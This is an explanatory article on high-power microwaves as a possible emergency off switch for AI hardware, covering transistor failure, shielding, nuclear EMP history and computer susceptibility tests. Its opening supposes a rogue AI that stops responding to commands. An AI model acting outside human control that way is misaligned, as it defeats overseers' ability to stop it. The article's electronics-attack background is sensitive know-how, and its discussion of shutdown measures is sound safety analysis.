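# High-power microwaves as an emergency off switch for AI hardware

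## How microwaves disturb a transistor

AI runs on computer chips made of transistors, which are microscopic switches that turn electric current on and off. Strong microwaves can stop transistors from switching correctly, so a microwave beam could in principle stop an AI system.

High-power microwaves (HPM) are intense radio energy, at frequencies from roughly 300 megahertz (MHz) to 300 gigahertz (GHz), used to disturb or damage electronics. Armed forces are already interested in them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, lists HPM weapons as a possible way to disable an adversary's electronics and communications without a projectile, and mentions missile salvos and drone swarms as targets. When a criminal or saboteur uses electromagnetic energy against electronics, engineers call this intentional electromagnetic interference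 (IEMI), though the physics is the same. Interest in using HPM against AI hardware comes from the fear of a rogue AI, meaning a system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. A kill switch, any means of stopping an AI system quickly in an emergency, would be most valuable if it still worked when the software no longer responded to commands, and microwaves do not depend on the software.

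They do need to reach the transistors, at a strength that matters, and then do something to them that lasts.

### Why "jamming" is a loose word for it

People sometimes describe the idea as jamming the AI, a term that comes from radio. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses "jammers" for illegal transmitters that block or interfere with authorized radio communications, such as cell phone calls and GPS signals.

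A jammer works because a radio receiver has to pick out a very faint signal. The antenna of a mobile phone far from a mast may deliver only a few millionths of a volt, and the receiver amplifies whatever arrives in its channel. A nearby transmitter of modest power can fill that channel with so much noise that the receiver can't separate out the message. The phone works again when the jammer is switched off, because nothing inside the phone has changed.

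A processor is much harder to drown out than a phone. Its signals run along metal tracks at around a volt, hundreds of thousands of times stronger than the phone's faint signal, and no antenna feeds those tracks. Outside energy has to get in by accident and still arrive at a strength comparable with the chip's own voltages. As in jamming, an unwanted signal overwhelms a wanted one, but the effects can last longer. David Stoudt, in Scientific American's *The Emerging Artificial Intelligence Era Faces a Growing Threat*, notes that the effects of microwave weapons, unlike those of conventional electronic warfare, often continue after the beam has stopped, and gives this as the reason drones fall when microwaves hit them. Stoudt advises on directed energy at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton and heads the field's professional society, so he has a stake in the technology, but the chip physics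 below supports his claim about lasting effects.

### From the source to the chip

A microwave source can disturb a transistor in five steps. The source radiates a field, the field weakens as it travels, some of its energy gets through the building and the computer's case, conductors inside pick up that energy as a voltage, and the voltage reaches a transistor. A loss at any step reduces the voltage at the transistor.

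Distance comes first, and the rule for it is simple in free space, meaning with no walls, ground or other objects in the way. Energy that leaves an antenna spreads over an ever larger area. At twice the distance the same power covers four times the area, so each square meter receives a quarter of it. Engineers, however, usually state the strength of a field in volts per meter (V/m), and power goes with the square of that number. A quarter of the power therefore means half the field strength. If E is the field strength, P the radiated power and d the distance, then

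E ∝ √P / d

Field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so the power needed to produce a given field grows with the square of the distance. A source needs four times the power to produce the same field twice as far away, and a hundred times the power at ten times the distance.

An antenna can strengthen the field by concentrating the energy in one direction, and engineers include that gain in a figure called effective radiated power. Stoudt puts most microwave weapons in development somewhere between a million and a trillion watts on this measure, in pulses that typically last less than a millionth of a second. Because the field grows with the square root of the power, going from a million watts to a trillion, a millionfold increase, makes the field only a thousand times stronger at any given distance. The pulses are also so brief that the total energy is far smaller than the peak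 power suggests.

Next come the walls and the metal case. A conducting barrier weakens a field because the field drives currents in the metal, and those currents produce an opposing field. Engineers measure this shielding in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale:

shielding in dB = 20 × log₁₀ (field without the barrier / field with it)

Every 20 dB of shielding divides the field strength by ten. Decibels add, so a room with 40 dB of shielding and a cabinet inside it with 20 dB would, in the ideal case, provide 60 dB together and cut the field to a thousandth. The extra power that a source outside would need can then be calculated from the distance rule.

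| Shielding | Field that remains | Extra power for the same field inside | Same effect as moving the source away by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 1/10 | 100 times | 10 times the distance |
| 40 dB | 1/100 | 10,000 times | 100 times the distance |
| 60 dB | 1/1,000 | 1 million times | 1,000 times the distance |
| 80 dB | 1/10,000 | 100 million times | 10,000 times the distance |

The table simplifies how a real enclosure behaves. Shielding varies with frequency, and a seam that no longer closes properly can remove much of the protection the metal provides.

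*Overview of HPM Effects in Electronics* (Holloway, 2012), a short course from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes two kinds of coupling, the engineering term for how outside energy gets into a circuit. Front-door coupling goes through parts that exist to receive radio signals, such as a Bluetooth or wireless antenna. A designer can hardly shield an antenna without spoiling it, and the sensitive amplifier behind it may strengthen the unwanted signal, although filters in the receiver usually reject anything outside the receiver's own band. In back-door coupling, energy leaks in by any other path, such as ventilation holes, seams and cable openings, and acts on wiring that was not meant to be an antenna. A drone is exposed to both kinds because it depends on radio links, while a server that exchanges its data over cables is exposed mostly to back-door coupling.

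The field inside a computer case is hard to predict once microwaves enter through the back door. Their wavelengths range from one meter at the bottom of the HPM band to one millimeter at the top, so the case is often larger than the wavelength. When it is, the waves reflect back and forth inside and form a pattern of strong and weak spots. Holloway points out that the boundaries that shape this pattern are complicated and rarely stay the same. Even adding a cable can move the strong spots.

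Conductors turn the field into a voltage. In a steady field of 10 V/m, for example, two points ten centimeters apart along the field differ by one volt. A circuit track in a microwave field can pick up much less than this calculation suggests, or more, depending on its length, its direction and what it connects to. Tracks, together with parts of the chip's input circuits and the fine wires that join the chip to its package, also form resonant combinations, which respond strongly at particular frequencies. According to Holloway, such resonances can lower the level at which a circuit malfunctions. They are an unintended result of the layout, and two computers of different makes will not share them.

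### The transistor as a switch

The most common type of transistor in digital chips has two contacts with a strip of silicon between them that normally does not conduct. A third contact, the gate, sits above the strip, separated from it by a very thin layer of insulating oxide. A voltage on the gate acts through the oxide to draw charge carriers into the strip, making it conduct. This voltage switches the transistor on and off with practically no current flowing through the gate.

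Nearly all digital chips use CMOS technology, which combines two complementary types of this transistor. NMOS transistors conduct when the gate voltage is high, and PMOS transistors conduct when it is low. The simplest useful circuit, the inverter, has one of each in series between the power supply and ground. The input goes to both gates, and the output comes from the point between the two transistors. A high input connects the output to ground, making it low, while a low input connects it to the supply, making it high. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the inverter turns each bit into its opposite. Designers build the rest of a processor from similar circuits.

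The Intel 386, a processor from 1985, had 285,000 transistors, according to Ken Shirriff's *Here be dragons* (2025), a study of how that chip protects its inputs. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, says its Rubin chip has 336 billion, more than a million times as many.

Digital circuits tolerate some disturbance, which is why ordinary radio waves do not crash computers. An inverter reads any voltage up to a certain level as a 0 and any voltage above a second, higher level as a 1, so small unwanted voltages do not change the result. Between the two levels is a narrow region where the circuit acts as an amplifier, and a tiny change at the input produces a large swing at the output. Normal signals cross this region too quickly for the amplification to matter. Errors start when an outside voltage pushes a signal into or across the region.

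### Wrong bits and shifted operating points

The simplest fault is a wrong bit. If the microwave signal is slow enough for the circuit to follow and large enough to cross both levels, the inverter switches back and forth with it. Holloway shows a test chip whose output flips at the frequency of the injected signal.

Microwaves can disturb a chip even at frequencies too high for its transistors to follow, because of the devices that protect its inputs from static electricity. A spark from a carpet can carry 3,000 volts or more, and static electricity can punch through the oxide under a transistor's gate. The protective devices lead excess voltage away to the supply or to ground. Shirriff shows that on the 386 they fill far more of the chip's surface than the small circuits they protect. They work well against sparks. A current Intel chip is tested at 500 or 2,000 volts, depending on the procedure,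 although its transistors run on about a volt.

Those protective devices contain diodes, which let current through more easily in one direction than in the other. A microwave signal swings equally far up and down, so its average voltage is zero. A diode cuts off part of each downward swing, which shifts the average above zero and leaves a steady voltage at the input. This effect is called rectification. The circuit can respond to the steady voltage even though it cannot follow the microwaves themselves.

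Holloway reports that University of Maryland researchers fed microwave signals directly into a specially made chip and a commercial one, both with a 3-volt supply. On the special chip, the steady voltage leveled off at about half the supply voltage under some conditions because the upper and lower protective devices balanced each other. Under other conditions, one device rectified better than the other and the voltage kept climbing. Once the voltage passed the upper level, the output flipped to the wrong value and stayed wrong for as long as the signal lasted. When the voltage settled in the narrow amplifying region, the output oscillated irregularly. In one case, the chip oscillated at a frequency nearly thirty times lower than the input signal's, which the researchers traced to a resonance in the chip's power wiring.

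When the operating point shifts, the transistors are intact and respond correctly to the voltage at their gates, but that voltage has changed. The experiments show what the voltage does after it reaches the input. They are limited as evidence about whole computers because a cable delivered the signal straight to the input, bypassing every loss between a source and a chip.

A disturbance can also upset a processor's timing. The processor works in step with a clock, and its storage circuits take in a new value at each tick. Shirriff explains that if an input changes at exactly that moment, the circuit very rarely hangs for a while between 0 and 1. One part of the processor may then act as though a signal had arrived while another acts as though it had not. Chips contain special circuits to guard against this for signals from outside, whose timing nobody can control. Signals inside the chip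 normally keep to a schedule that prevents the problem, but a disturbance that makes one early or late removes that protection.

A single wrong bit may have no effect, either because the program never uses that value again or because error-correcting circuits repair it. But if the wrong bit is in the address of the next instruction, the processor runs the wrong code and the machine freezes or restarts. The outcome depends on what the computer was doing in that fraction of a second. Holloway therefore calls the effects highly probabilistic and considers it impossible to work out a whole system's vulnerability from first principles. His example of a chip too complex for that was an Intel processor with 1.4 billion transistors, and Rubin has 240 times as many. More transistors do not by themselves make a chip more fragile, but they make it impossible to calculate what a pulse would do, so testing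 is the only way to find out.

### Latch-up and burnout

Latch-up occurs because the silicon regions that make up the NMOS and PMOS transistors also form a pair of unwanted bipolar transistors. These are normally off. If an input voltage rises above the supply or drops below ground, current can leak into the silicon and switch one of them on. That one switches on the other, which holds the first one on, and the pair then connects the power supply almost directly to ground. A large current keeps flowing after the pulse ends, until someone removes the power, and may overheat the chip or melt its connecting wires.

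Holloway counts latch-up as damage because the short circuit will most likely burn out the device. That seems a little too strong as a general rule. Shirriff describes protective parts for satellites, where radiation causes the same fault. These parts detect the excess current and briefly switch the chip off and on again, after which it works normally. The outcome depends on how much current the supply can deliver and how soon it stops. Manufacturers have also worked on the problem for decades. The 386 already had rings of doped silicon around its input and output transistors to catch stray currents, and later designs add insulating trenches. The remedy for latch-up is to cut the power, and anyone who can do that to an AI system can already turn it off without microwaves.

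Burnout is permanent damage. In one form, a high voltage across a junction, the boundary between two differently treated regions of silicon, accelerates electrons until they knock loose other electrons, which then knock loose more. The current rises rapidly in this avalanche, and the heat deforms the junction. In another form, the insulation breaks down. Silicon dioxide withstands roughly one volt per nanometer of thickness, according to Holloway's overview. It lists gate oxides 7.9 nanometers thick for a 1995 process and 1.25 nanometers thick for a 2006 process, so the voltage a gate could reliably withstand fell from about eight volts to little more than one. (Later chips use other insulating materials, so this simple calculation no longer works for them.) Sparks across the surface of a chip can also melt its metal tracks.

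Newer chips have thinner insulation, and people have long argued that this makes them easier to destroy. The Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices* (2008) records a dispute over this argument in connection with nuclear pulses. Some analysts held that electronics grow more vulnerable as circuits shrink, while others pointed to limited tests in which modern commercial equipment was surprisingly resistant. Both can be right, because the thickness of the gate oxide matters only for voltage that reaches the gate, and the case, the circuit board and the protective devices all come before it.

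### Upset and damage

For an off switch, the important distinction is between upset and lasting damage. An upset is a temporary fault, such as a wrong bit or a crash, that ends by itself or after a restart. A damaged machine stays down until someone replaces the broken parts. Upset takes less energy, as Holloway notes, so a weak or distant source is more likely to cause upset than damage.

Upset alone can be enough for a microwave weapon to stop a drone, because a drone that loses control for a second or two may hit the ground. If a server crashes, an operator or an automatic routine can restart it, and it will load the same software as before. Upset could interrupt an AI system, possibly at a useful moment, but keeping the system off would take repeated pulses or control over the restart. Only damage keeps a machine off without further effort. Damage requires more energy at the chip than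 upset does, and distance and metal remove most of the weapon's energy before it gets there.

Someone outside the building who sees a system stop responding cannot reliably tell whether its chips have burned out or will be running again in five minutes.

### How HPM differs from a nuclear pulse

Popular accounts often treat microwave weapons and the electromagnetic pulse (EMP) of a nuclear bomb as one subject, which is easy to do because an EMP is any short, strong burst of electromagnetic energy. In 2008 the Congressional Research Service described high-power microwaves (HPM) as a smaller, non-nuclear way of making one. The nuclear kind is called high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) and became notorious after American and Soviet tests in 1962.

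A HEMP begins with a nuclear explosion high above the ground. The gamma radiation interacts with the atmosphere and almost instantly produces an intense field over a very wide area. HPM comes from electrical equipment and an antenna, or from a device that converts the energy of an explosive, and affects a much smaller area.

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) also differs from high-power microwaves (HPM) in frequency. The Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG), an online reference for US government construction, gives the range of HEMP effects as very low frequency to a few hundred megahertz, roughly where the HPM band begins. Low-frequency waves can be many kilometers long, and they act best on long conductors. A HEMP therefore drives damaging currents through power and communication lines, much as a solar storm does, and can wreck the grid's transformers. Microwaves have wavelengths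 of a meter or less, so they act better on short conductors and can pass through small openings. They can affect a computer directly, whereas much of the harm from a HEMP comes through cables or from the loss of the grid.

For an AI off switch, how far the effects reach matters most. A HEMP cannot be confined to one data center. It would also hit hospitals and water supplies, and the commission that Congress set up to study the threat warned that many people might die if much of the power system stayed down for long. HPM is at least conceivable as a switch because its effects stay local. The commission's 2004 and 2008 reports dealt only with the nuclear pulse, so their estimates are not evidence of what a microwave source would do to a building full of computers.

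## 1962 to the 1980s: nuclear tests and the first theory of chip damage

At the first atomic test, in 1945, the team shielded its electronic equipment, reportedly because Enrico Fermi expected the explosion to give off radio energy. British instruments failed during tests in 1952 and 1953, and the British blamed this energy, which they called "radioflash". *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010), a report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lists both cases.

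For a long time, few people thought EMP mattered much. The 1957 edition of the US government's textbook on nuclear weapons did not mention it. According to *The Electromagnetic Pulse and Its Effects*, a chapter in a later edition, people recognized around 1960 that civilian and military systems might be vulnerable. Even then, as Crawford (2021) notes in a newsletter, planners did not usually treat EMP as a major consideration in using nuclear weapons, but that changed in 1962.

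### Starfish Prime and the Honolulu streetlights

On July 8, 1962, at about 11 p.m. Hawaiian time, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 km above Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. The test, Starfish Prime, produced a much stronger pulse than the researchers had planned for, and some of their recordings went off the scale. Honolulu was about 1,400 km away, almost at the edge of the area with a line of sight to the burst.

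Savage and colleagues list the effects reported in Hawaii. Burglar alarms and air raid sirens sounded. Some streetlights went out while others came on. A microwave telecommunications system failed, and the pulse damaged an experiment's radio transmitter.

The streetlights are the only one of these cases analyzed in much detail. Vittitoe (1989), in *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, reconstructed the circuits from old drawings, repair notes and the memories of the people who had maintained them. About 30 strings of lights failed, roughly 1% of those on Oahu. Each string typically had about 20 lamps in series, so the same current ran through every lamp, and a transformer supplied that current. An unusual fuse, made of two lead disks with a thin plastic washer between them, was connected across the transformer's output.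 If the string broke, the voltage rose, a spark jumped between the disks, and the current flowed through them instead of the lamps.

The pulse set off the same spark in intact strings. The lead melted and formed a permanent short circuit, and the lamps went dark. No lamp filaments failed. A repairman could file the disks clean and put them back in about five minutes.

Vittitoe estimated that most of the energy that melted the lead came from the streetlights' own transformer. The pulse only had to start the spark, much as a brief disturbance is enough to start latch-up in a chip.

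Vittitoe rejected an early idea that the flash in the sky had put the lights out by confusing the photocells that switched them on at dusk. The photocells took several seconds to several minutes to react, and an engineer watching from a hillside saw no lights switch off. Severe storms typically knocked out about four strings, so losing 30 at once was far outside normal experience. Calculations put the peak field at Honolulu at 5,600 V/m, probably accurate to within a factor of two. In one of the failed circuits, that field would induce a voltage right at the fuse's threshold, which would explain why some strings failed and most did not.

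Savage and colleagues make the margin look much larger by comparing an estimated failure level of 14 amperes with a calculated current of 140 amperes. But in Vittitoe's analysis, a current of that size flowed in the same direction along both wires of the circuit and did not blow the fuses at the transformers. The voltage between the two wires blew those fuses, and it was barely high enough. The 140 amperes should have blown the smaller fuses at the individual lamps, but those survived, apparently because the pulse ended before they could respond.

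Rabinowitz, in *Effect of the Fast Nuclear Electromagnetic Pulse on the Electric Power Grid*, makes the case for taking the incident lightly. He worked at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US power industry's research body, and describes the lighting system as antiquated and already prone to failure. He estimates that 1% to 3% of the streetlights failed. The local power company reported no broken lines or tripped circuit breakers, and telephone, radio and television kept working. The small percentage is a little misleading, though, because only some of the lights were on vulnerable circuits. Vittitoe speculated that nearer 15% of the most exposed circuits might have failed.

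Hawaii kept its electricity and telephone service in 1962, though one telecommunications link may well have failed. Later accounts have still described a blackout. *Electromagnetic Pulse Attack Would Devastate Hawaii* (2017), an article on Military.com, quotes the deputy head of the state's emergency agency, who recalled the test and said of such a blast that "as we've seen, it shuts down power and phones".

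### How a burst in space makes a pulse

When the bomb went off, no theory predicted a field of the right size. The physicist Hans Bethe's 1957 estimate was far too low because it left out the Earth's magnetic field.

The accepted explanation, which Savage and colleagues set out, starts with gamma rays, which carry only about 0.1% of the bomb's energy. They travel freely through space, but between about 40 and 20 km above the ground the air is dense enough to stop them. There they knock electrons out of air molecules, mostly forward, away from the bomb. Bethe's estimate covered this forward motion, which produces a field that stays high in the atmosphere.

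The Earth's magnetic field then bends the paths of the electrons, all in the same direction and at nearly the same time. Electrons moving sideways together form an electric current, which emits a radio wave like the current in a transmitting antenna. The wave and the gamma rays both travel at the speed of light, so they stay together as the gamma rays knock loose more electrons farther down. Each layer of air adds to the passing wave, and the field builds up over tens of kilometers.

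The air limits the field because the fast electrons free many slower ones, which make the air conductive, and the resulting currents oppose the field. Conrad Longmire and, independently, William Karzas and Richard Latter worked out this theory in the mid-1960s. By then the nuclear powers had moved their tests underground, so nobody could repeat the experiment. Researchers instead went back to the old recordings, corrected them for distortion by the instruments and the aircraft carrying them, and found that the corrected measurements agreed very well with the theory.

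Engineers divide the full pulse into three parts, called E1, E2 and E3.

| Part | When it arrives | What causes it | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Within the first microsecond | Electrons knocked loose by gamma rays coming directly from the bomb | Electronics, and the cables attached to them |
| E2 | After E1, and much weaker | Scattered gamma rays, and gamma rays produced by neutrons | Usually of little interest next to E1 |
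| E3 | Last, for up to about 100 seconds | The explosion disturbs the Earth's magnetic field | Very long lines, above all in the power grid |

E1 is the part of the pulse that matters for electronics. Rabinowitz puts the field of the slow part, E3, below 0.1 V/m. At that limit, the voltage could reach 10,000 volts along a 100 km power line, but only a thousandth of a volt along a one-centimeter wire, which is too little to affect a chip. E1 is hundreds of thousands of times stronger at its peak, so it can induce a significant voltage even in short conductors.

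### The Soviet tests

In October and November 1962 the Soviet Union set off three 300-kiloton warheads high above Kazakhstan. Savage and colleagues consider these tests more relevant than Starfish Prime because they took place over land, with power and telephone lines underneath.

The damage was also more serious. An overhead communication line failed, and so did a buried one more than 600 km from the point below the burst. Insulators on a power line broke down, which short-circuited the line, and some wires came off their poles and fell to the ground. Diesel generators failed, and radar and antenna systems had problems. Savage and colleagues attribute the generator, insulator and antenna failures to E1, and think the later parts of the pulse contributed to the two communication line failures. This makes good sense for the buried line, because a meter or two of soil protects a cable well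 against E1.

The evidence for these reports is thinner than the evidence for the streetlight failures. Outsiders know about them largely from a talk that the Russian scientist Vladimir Loborev gave in 1994, more than thirty years after the tests, and from one of its slides, which William Radasky of Metatech annotated from the talk. The failures are plausible, and nobody has shown them to be wrong. But outsiders can't check whether the pulse could have caused each one, because there is no equivalent of Vittitoe's reconstruction, with circuit drawings and repair notes. The equipment, like Hawaii's, was old even for its time, and none of it was a digital computer.

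### The benchmark of 50,000 volts per meter

Since nobody could measure more pulses, engineers agreed on a standard pulse to design against. EPRI's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects* gives the usual peak for E1 as up to 50,000 volts per meter, about nine times the field that Vittitoe used for Honolulu.

Two ends of a conductor one centimeter long, lying along such a field, would differ by

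50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V

The number applies to a bare conductor in the full field, without a metal case around it or protective devices at the chip's inputs. It therefore doesn't mean that the field would certainly destroy a modern processor, even though one runs on about one volt.

Rabinowitz thought the benchmark was much too high. He calculated that if a pulse of this strength covered the entire area within sight of the Starfish burst, about 14 million square kilometers, it would carry six times as much energy as all the gamma rays that the bomb sent toward the Earth. Only about 1% of the gamma-ray energy turns into radio waves, so the pulse would carry 600 times as much energy as the gamma rays could have supplied to it.

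This is a good argument against popular maps that show 50,000 V/m from coast to coast, but a weaker one against 50,000 V/m as the peak in the worst place. The field varies widely across the exposed area, and in an example calculated by Savage and colleagues, the average was only about a tenth of the maximum. Because energy is proportional to the square of the field, this removes much of the discrepancy. Rabinowitz also calculated lower limits for the field at individual places, but the agreement between the theory and the old recordings counts against him there. At Honolulu's distance the two sides hardly differ, since he estimates 3,200 V/m and the other side's figure is 5,600 V/m with an uncertainty of a factor of two.

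### The Wunsch-Bell relation

To predict whether a transistor would survive, engineers needed to know both the strength of the field outside and how much electrical power the component could take before it burned out. Wunsch and Bell (1968) gave the first widely used answer to the second question in *Determination of Threshold Failure Levels of Semiconductor Diodes and Transistors*. They sent pulses of up to two kilowatts, lasting between 0.1 and 20 microseconds, through about 80 types of silicon diodes and transistors.

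These components fail at the junctions between differently treated regions of silicon. *A Review of the Physics and Response Models for Burnout* (Orvis, Khanaka and Yee, 1984) describes the usual process, in which current heats the junction until, at several hundred degrees, the heat starts to free additional charge carriers. These lower the resistance, so more current flows and heats the junction further. The current tends to crowd into a small spot, where the silicon can melt.

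Wunsch and Bell reduced this to a problem of heat flow. They treated the junction as a thin sheet that produces heat, with silicon extending away from it on both sides, and asked how much power would bring the sheet to its melting point by the end of the pulse. The answer is

P/A = √(πκρc) × (Tₘ − T₀) / √t

P is the power going into the junction, A is the junction's area and t is the length of the pulse. The thermal conductivity κ, the density ρ and the heat capacity c are properties of silicon, Tₘ is its melting point of 1,415 °C, and T₀ is the temperature at the start. For a given material and starting temperature, only the duration is left:

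P/A ∝ 1/√t

The square root comes from the way heat spreads. Heat travels only twice as far into the silicon in four times the time. A pulse four times as long therefore has to heat twice as much material, which takes twice the energy. Because the pulse delivers that energy over four times as long, it needs only half the power.

If a 10-microsecond pulse is just strong enough to destroy a junction, a 1-microsecond pulse needs √10, or about 3.2, times as much power to do the same. It lasts only a tenth as long, so it needs 3.2 / 10, or about a third, of the energy. Shorter pulses need less energy because less heat escapes from the junction during the pulse.

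This energy saving stops below about 0.1 microseconds, because the heat hardly has time to leave the junction and the same amount of silicon has to melt however short the pulse is. The energy needed is then constant, so the power must rise in proportion to 1/t, and a pulse ten times shorter needs ten times the power. Very short pulses can also cause a different, faster kind of breakdown that has little to do with heat flow. When a pulse is long enough for heat to drain away as fast as it arrives, the power needed no longer depends on the duration.

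The formula is rough even in the range where it applies, and Wunsch and Bell offered it for order-of-magnitude estimates. Measured failure levels were on average about a tenth of what the theory predicted. Wunsch and Bell corrected for this by assuming that the current passes through only a tenth of the junction, which is reasonable given the hot spots, but the scatter remained very large. Orvis and colleagues show big differences between transistors of a single type from sixteen manufacturers, and note that even components cut from the same wafer vary.

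Applying the relation to AI chips raises another problem, because it does not describe failures in metal wiring or oxide. Orvis and colleagues cite a study in which junctions accounted for about 90% of the failures in bipolar components, the older type of transistor. In metal-oxide-semiconductor components, the family that includes today's CMOS processors, 63% of the failures were in the metal wiring and 27% in the oxide. The relation also starts from the power that has already reached the junction, so it cannot predict what a given field outside a computer would do.

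### Tubes, transistors and long cables

In 1962 most electronic equipment still used vacuum tubes, often in heavy metal cases, and the power grid relied on bulky mechanical relays. By the 1980s transistors and integrated circuits had replaced nearly all of these, and engineers generally believed the new equipment was more fragile. Wunsch and Bell had already called semiconductors the weakest elements of most circuits. Small components should also fail first under their relation, because failure power is proportional to junction area. A junction with a hundredth of the area fails at a hundredth of the power, and the components they tested differed in area by a factor of a thousand.

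An article in The Space Review goes further and says modern chips are about a million times more sensitive to E1 than the electronics of the early 1960s. Bare modern components are surely more sensitive, but a single number for all equipment is hard to believe because even transistors of the same type differ so much. The number also doesn't account for the protection around the chip.

The other common belief was that the pulse would reach electronics mainly through long cables. Savage and colleagues calculate that a wire 100 meters long and five meters above the ground can pick up hundreds of amperes from E1 and deliver them to whatever is connected at the end. Longer wires collect more, but beyond about a kilometer, losses along the wire cancel the gain. In both Honolulu and Kazakhstan, much of the known damage involved equipment attached to long lines.

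Engineers could calculate the current in such a line fairly well, but according to Savage and colleagues, their predictions of which part of a system would then fail were typically very inaccurate. The US armed forces therefore built simulators to expose whole systems to an artificial pulse. One of the first, completed in 1967, was for testing missiles.

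## From the 1990s: testing what microwaves do to computers

In 1984 the International Union of Radio Science (URSI) adopted a resolution on the harm that the pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion could do. Over the next fifteen years, engineers began to worry about strong radio sources that needed no bomb and that a private group might obtain. In August 1999 URSI adopted a resolution on the criminal use of such sources.

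According to Radasky and Bäckström (2014), in *Brief historical review and bibliography for Intentional Electromagnetic Interference (IEMI)*, engineers began to fear in the late 1990s that terrorists, criminals or hackers could use high-power electromagnetic sources against power, telecommunications and transport systems. These systems by then ran on computers, and antennas and high-power sources made from solid-state components had improved.

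### Rumors, hearings and a definition

Some of the early alarm rested on very little evidence. *Class III InfoWar* (1996), a message posted to an internet mailing list, discussed a Sunday Times headline about gangs and £400 million in London's financial district. It suggested that "HERF" (high-energy radio frequency) guns might be among the weapons involved. We can learn little from the message beyond the mood in 1996.

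The US Congress also held a hearing on these weapons, before its Joint Economic Committee. Saxton (1998), the committee's chairman, opened it in *Radio Frequency Weapons and Proliferation* by recalling that a general had warned the committee about them the year before. Alan Kehs, a physicist at the Army Research Laboratory who led the armed forces' joint panel on HPM technology, also testified. Kehs (1998) explained in *The Radio Frequency Weapons Threat and Proliferation of Radio Frequency Weapons* that military electronics usually have some shielding, while commercial designers cared only about meeting the FCC's limits on interference. He said nobody knew how commercial systems would stand up to a concerted attack.

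Kehs had spent most of twenty years working on these weapons, so his admission is fairly credible. But he also told the committee that he could not say in public how much power it takes to cause problems, so it is hard to tell from his testimony how much the armed forces didn't know and how much they kept secret.

In its 1999 resolution, URSI defined the criminal use of electromagnetic tools as the "intentional malicious generation of electromagnetic energy" that puts noise or signals into electrical and electronic systems, disrupting, confusing or damaging them "for terrorist or criminal purposes". Radasky and Savage (2010), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference (IEMI) and Its Impact on the U.S. Power Grid*, trace the wording to a workshop in Zurich in February 1999. Researchers first called the field "EM terrorism" and later settled on IEMI, which also covers acts with other motives.

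The definition depends on the operator's intent and sets no minimum power, so it covers even a cheap jammer in a thief's pocket. It would not cover a government that lawfully used microwaves to stop a computer, although the effect on the computer would be the same.

URSI asked scientists to study the levels at which equipment fails, find ways to protect it, develop good test methods, and provide data for standards. It argued that the work was urgent because radio fields pass through fences and walls, so an attacker could act unseen. The same year, the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes technical standards for electrical equipment, added IEMI to its existing work on the nuclear pulse.

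### Accidents and crimes

Radio energy had already disturbed equipment by accident. Radasky and Savage describe early antilock brakes that malfunctioned on a German autobahn when cars passed a radio transmitter. A mesh screen solved the problem. In another case, a heart attack patient's monitor and defibrillator shut down every time the ambulance crew used the radio, and the patient died. The ambulance's roof contained fiberglass and let the radio's field into the back.

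They also blame radio energy for the 1967 fire on the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal, which killed 134 people. In their account, the ship's radar set off a weapon on a parked aircraft because a cable's shield was poorly connected. The more common explanation is a power surge inside the aircraft, so this case is weaker than the other two.

For deliberate attacks, Sabath, in *Threat of Electromagnetic Terrorism*, collected the criminal cases in the public literature. Sabath worked at the German armed forces' research institute for protective technologies. He counts eight cases but lists seven:

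- a gaming machine in Japan that paid out a false win
- the security system of a jeweler's shop in St. Petersburg
- police radio in Dagestan, during a raid by Chechen rebels
- the security systems of limousines in several European cities
- a security system that Chechen rebels defeated to enter a guarded area
- a bank's computer network in the Netherlands, which a man disrupted after the bank refused him a loan
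- a telephone exchange in Moscow.

Two of these, the police radio and the limousines, were ordinary jamming. Only the Dutch case involved a network of office computers. In all seven, the criminals disabled equipment or made it malfunction, and Sabath does not mention any that burned out.

The list's reliability is uncertain. Radasky and Savage wrote in 2010 that clear and well-documented proof of attacks on civil facilities was still elusive, and Sabath's sources are mostly conference papers that retell the cases. Radasky goes much further in *Fear of Frying* (2014), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, saying that attacks are happening and that victims usually hush them up. Such hushed-up attacks may well exist, but nobody can count them. His example is the jamming of satellite navigation near South Korea's airports in 2012, which more than 500 aircraft reported. That incident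 was serious, but it was ordinary jamming and is not evidence that a computer would crash. Radasky's company, Metatech, also makes its money by advising on electromagnetic problems.

The case histories therefore show almost nothing about what strong microwaves do to a computer, so researchers had to expose computers to a microwave source to find out.

### Twelve computers without their cases

Camp and Garbe (2004) tested twelve personal computers at the University of Hanover for a research institute of the German armed forces, and reported the results in *Susceptibility of personal computer systems to electromagnetic pulses with double exponential character*. The oldest computer had an Intel 8088 processor, with 28,000 transistors and a clock rate of 5 MHz. The newest had a Pentium III, with 28.1 million transistors and a clock rate of 500 MHz.

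The researchers removed nearly everything that could protect a computer or complicate the result, including the case and outside cables. This left the mainboard (the large circuit board that connects the parts), the processor, the memory and a battery supply. Each machine loaded a simple operating system and a test program from a floppy disk, and then the researchers removed the disk drive too. They placed the bare machine in a waveguide, a metal structure that carries a wave of known strength past the object inside it. A card with colored lights showed whether the computer was still working.

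Then they fired pulses and counted. A "breakdown" meant that the machine stopped but worked again after a reset, which is an upset in the sense of the opening section. "Destruction" meant that it needed a repair. Their main measure was the breakdown failure rate:

failure rate = number of breakdowns / number of pulses

If 100 pulses of the same strength crash a computer 40 times, the failure rate at that field strength is 0.4. The rate was zero below a certain field strength, then rose steadily until it reached one, where every pulse caused a crash. Because the rise was gradual, Camp and Garbe defined the threshold as the field strength at which the rate reaches 5% of its maximum. They also measured the width of the range over which the rate rises from 5% to 95%.

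Both the threshold and the width of the uncertain zone fell strongly from the oldest computers to the newest. The narrower zone may only reflect the lower threshold, because if a computer needs half the field for every point on its curve, the difference in field between any two points also halves.

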